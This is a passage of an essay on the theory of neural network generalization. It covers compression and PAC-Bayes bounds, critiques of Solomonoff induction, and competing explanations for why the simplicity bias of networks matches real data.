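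true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where m is the number of training examples.

If N functions have equal prior probability, ln(1/P(h)) is ln N, which gives a classical bound for a finite class. If a function with a K-bit description has probability 2^(−K), the result is the bound for short functions. The two guarantees therefore have the same basis. Each requires a choice before seeing the data, of a class for the first and a prior for the second, and then holds in any world. Even the 1,000 coin-toss functions are simple in a code that gives each a ten-bit number.

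The theorem also weakens the objection about language, because it holds for any code fixed in advance. A badly chosen code only makes the bound too high to be useful. Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues, who used such a bound to show, with at least 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR10. They compressed the network and measured its size, so they didn't have to assume that its function had a short description.

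Sterkenburg and colleagues anticipate this reply by pointing out that such a bound is tight only if the prior suits the data. But classical theory has a similar requirement, since it can explain low error only if a small class contains a good function. So the claim that theorems connect generalization only to classes is too strong. The part of the gap that remains is why real data have short descriptions in codes that people choose in advance.

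This reply works less well when some training labels are wrong. Suppose a network fits 50,000 labels from ten classes, and a random 10% of them are wrong. A description of its function has to record those errors, which takes about 39,000 bits, so the bound allows a gap of 52 percentage points between training and true error. Larger training sets don't help, because the number of errors grows in proportion to the number of labels. The bound therefore can't explain how a network that has memorized many wrong labels could still come close to the best possible predictions.

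Goldblum and colleagues give a more empirical answer to the objection about language. A language in which random labels have a short description exists, but designing it requires already knowing the labels. Ordinary compression tools were designed without such knowledge, and they still compress many real datasets. The compressibility of real data is therefore more than a matter of convention, although this doesn't explain where it comes from.

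The objection applies least to the work of Mingard and colleagues, because they measured the prior directly. The probability that a network with random weights computes a given function does not depend on the language used to describe that function.

### Does Solomonoff induction justify the bias?

Some researchers connect the simplicity bias of networks with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method from 1964 for predicting sequences of bits. The method assigns each sequence the probability that a computer able to run any program would print it if each bit of the program were chosen by a coin toss. Any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L), so sequences with short programs are more probable. To predict the next bit, the method compares the probabilities of the two possible continuations. Its predictions eventually become correct for every pattern that a computer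 program can generate.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that the method is reliable because it gives every computable hypothesis some weight, not because of simplicity. The method is equivalent to a weighted average of hypotheses. If a hypothesis has weight w, the average does worse than that hypothesis by at most log₂(1/w) bits in total, even over an endless sequence. For a weight of one in a million, the gap is at most 20 bits, whether the hypothesis is simple or not. Sterkenburg also points out that one can define the same family of predictors without coin tosses or program lengths.

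No computer can carry out the method either, as an argument from the 1960s by the philosopher Hilary Putnam implies. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

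Advocates treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal that practical methods approximate. Sterkenburg replies that this description is uninformative, because any practical predictor counts as an approximation for some choice of universal computer and some limit on running time. An approximation also loses the guarantee that made the ideal attractive.

He applies this criticism to Mingard and colleagues, who see a qualitative similarity between networks and Solomonoff induction. In his view, their measured prior is interesting, but calling it a stand-in for a universal prior adds nothing, and the finding is only a starting point for asking which kinds of data this prior suits. The criticism seems right, but it hardly affects their results, since none of their experiments depends on the similarity. Wilson derives his bound using a Solomonoff prior, but the bound holds for any prior, so the criticism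 doesn't affect it either. The argument is a stronger objection to the idea that a preference for short programs is the right bias for learning in general.

### A simple world or well-made datasets?

If theory alone doesn't guarantee the match between networks and data, something must have produced it. Human learners may have shaped language to suit themselves, but that wouldn't explain the match for data about forests or molecules, which they didn't shape.

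One proposal is that the world is simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss a version by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, whose principle of nomic simplicity states that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that no deeper principle justifies this one, but argues that inductive reasoning has to start somewhere. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to accept such a general assumption about the world. They add that treating the success of machine learning as evidence for a simple world doesn't explain that success. That need not be a problem, since one can infer a fire from smoke and then explain the smoke by the fire, but the explanation does need other evidence that the world is simple.

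A bigger difficulty is that simple laws don't guarantee learnable data. A cipher can be a short program, yet its output looks random to anyone without the key. The category "dog" doesn't appear in any law of physics, so even if the laws are very simple, a simple function may not be able to pick out dogs in photographs. The best evidence for this proposal would be a single bias that worked about equally well on measurements from many unrelated parts of nature, recorded without much selection. Methods unrelated to neural networks should then be able to compress the same measurements.

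Sterkenburg and colleagues also consider the possibility that people make the data simple. Researchers decide what to measure, which categories to use and which examples to keep. These choices may leave simple patterns that a network can find by searching through very many candidates, even though researchers don't put the patterns in by hand and an image classifier receives only raw pixel values. CIFAR10, for example, has separate classes for frogs and trucks, and no class for mixtures of the two.

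Teney and colleagues' experiments suggest that such choices can matter. Ordinary networks had much more trouble with the same images and classes when they had to output the class number as a single value. But this proposal covers some data better than others. Sterkenburg and colleagues acknowledge that people hardly construct the text that developers collect from the internet. One could test the proposal by keeping the network and data source fixed while varying how people select and categorize the examples. If their choices are the main cause of the match, networks should lose most of their advantage over guessing when the categories are less natural or the selection is less careful.

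Perhaps bias and world match for different reasons in different domains, and there is no general explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this view as a retreat from the generality of classical theory, and cite Batterman and Woodward's account of photographs as a developed example. The view makes sense of the pixel shuffle, which harmed only the network that relied on neighbouring pixels, and of the activation function that helped on SVHN but did harm on MNIST. More cases of a bias helping in one domain and harming in another would support it. Its weakness is that it makes the success of similar networks in so many domains look like a coincidence.

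### Selection by engineers

The match may also come from how engineers choose the learner. They have tried many network designs and kept those that worked, and they build in what they know about the data. A University of Oxford article on the work of Ard Louis, one of Mingard's co-authors, gives the example of convolutional networks, which perform well on images because their design reflects the symmetry of images under shifts. Practitioners also choose starting weights that lead to good results, so they would have little reason to use the chaotic network in Mingard and colleagues' experiment.

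A rough calculation shows how much blind trial and error could achieve. Suppose engineers produce designs at random for the seven-bit Boolean functions, again with 64 training examples, and that on average a design with random weights fits all 64 labels with probability 2^(−64), as a learner with no bias would. The best of N designs can have at most N times the average probability. With a million designs, that is about 2^(−44), which lowers the limit on test error from 69% to 48%, barely below the 50% error expected from guessing.

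Engineers can do better than this because they learn from earlier designs and know something about the data. But the calculation suggests that selection works well only if many of the available designs already have a useful bias. Plain fully connected networks seem to have one, even though nobody designed them for Boolean functions.

If selection were the main cause, networks should be a much worse match for tasks that played no part in their development. The evidence so far is mixed. Standard transformers, which engineers developed largely for text, leave a lot of room for improvement on arithmetic, as this explanation predicts. But Goldblum and colleagues got good predictions on tabular data from a convolutional network, which suggests that selection for images is not the whole explanation. A cleaner test would compare designs that predate a task with later designs that engineers tuned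 on it.

### Natural processes that favour simple outputs

Kamaludin Dingle, Iain Johnston, Ard Louis and others have proposed that nature and networks favour simple outputs for the same reason. The bound on the probability of complex functions applies to any process that turns random inputs into outputs by a fixed rule, not just to networks, and it is informative if the rule is short to describe compared with the outputs. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (2025) lists many systems in which researchers have seen this bias towards simple outputs, including protein structures, RNA, differential equations, deep networks and models of financial markets.

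*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2020) applies the same approach to a perceptron, a network with only one unit. A perceptron with seven inputs has eight adjustable numbers. At three bits each, they have 2^24 (about 16.8 million) possible settings, which is few enough to try them all and count how often each Boolean function occurs, without random sampling.

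In evolution, random mutations take the place of random weights. Symmetrical protein complexes may be common partly because they need fewer genetic instructions, and mutations are more likely to produce a shorter set of instructions by chance. According to the University of Oxford article, the bias in networks has the same mathematical form as the one in evolution and "must mirror something deep about the structure of the natural world".

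If this is right, the match doesn't depend on engineers or on carefully built datasets. The choice of language also becomes less of a problem. If the rules of a natural process and of a network both have short descriptions in the same ordinary language, the most common outputs of both must also have fairly short descriptions in that language.

However, the bound allows some simple outputs to be rare. Nature and a network could both favour simple functions but favour different ones, so a similar mathematical form doesn't guarantee that their biases match. For example, networks have trouble with parity, even though a short program can compute it. The target functions in machine learning also often depend on human categories, and it isn't obvious that these arise in the same way as RNA shapes.

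The University of Oxford article illustrates the match with a convolutional network that greatly sped up simulations of fluid flow, although it could have fitted its training data in countless ways that violate the equations of fluid dynamics. But in their basic form, these equations relate each point to its immediate surroundings and are the same at every point, and convolutional networks have both properties built in. The network's success therefore supports the explanations based on engineering and on particular domains at least as well as it supports a tendency common to nature and networks.

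Better evidence would come from comparing outputs of equal complexity. If nature and networks share more than a general preference for simplicity, a network should give higher probability to the outputs that a natural process produces more often. Plain networks would be best for this test, because a convolutional network's biases partly reflect its engineers' choices. The idea also predicts that networks do badly on processes that often produce complex outputs. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* (2024) investigates where simplicity bias stops applying in systems that evolve over time, and such systems would be a natural place to test this prediction.
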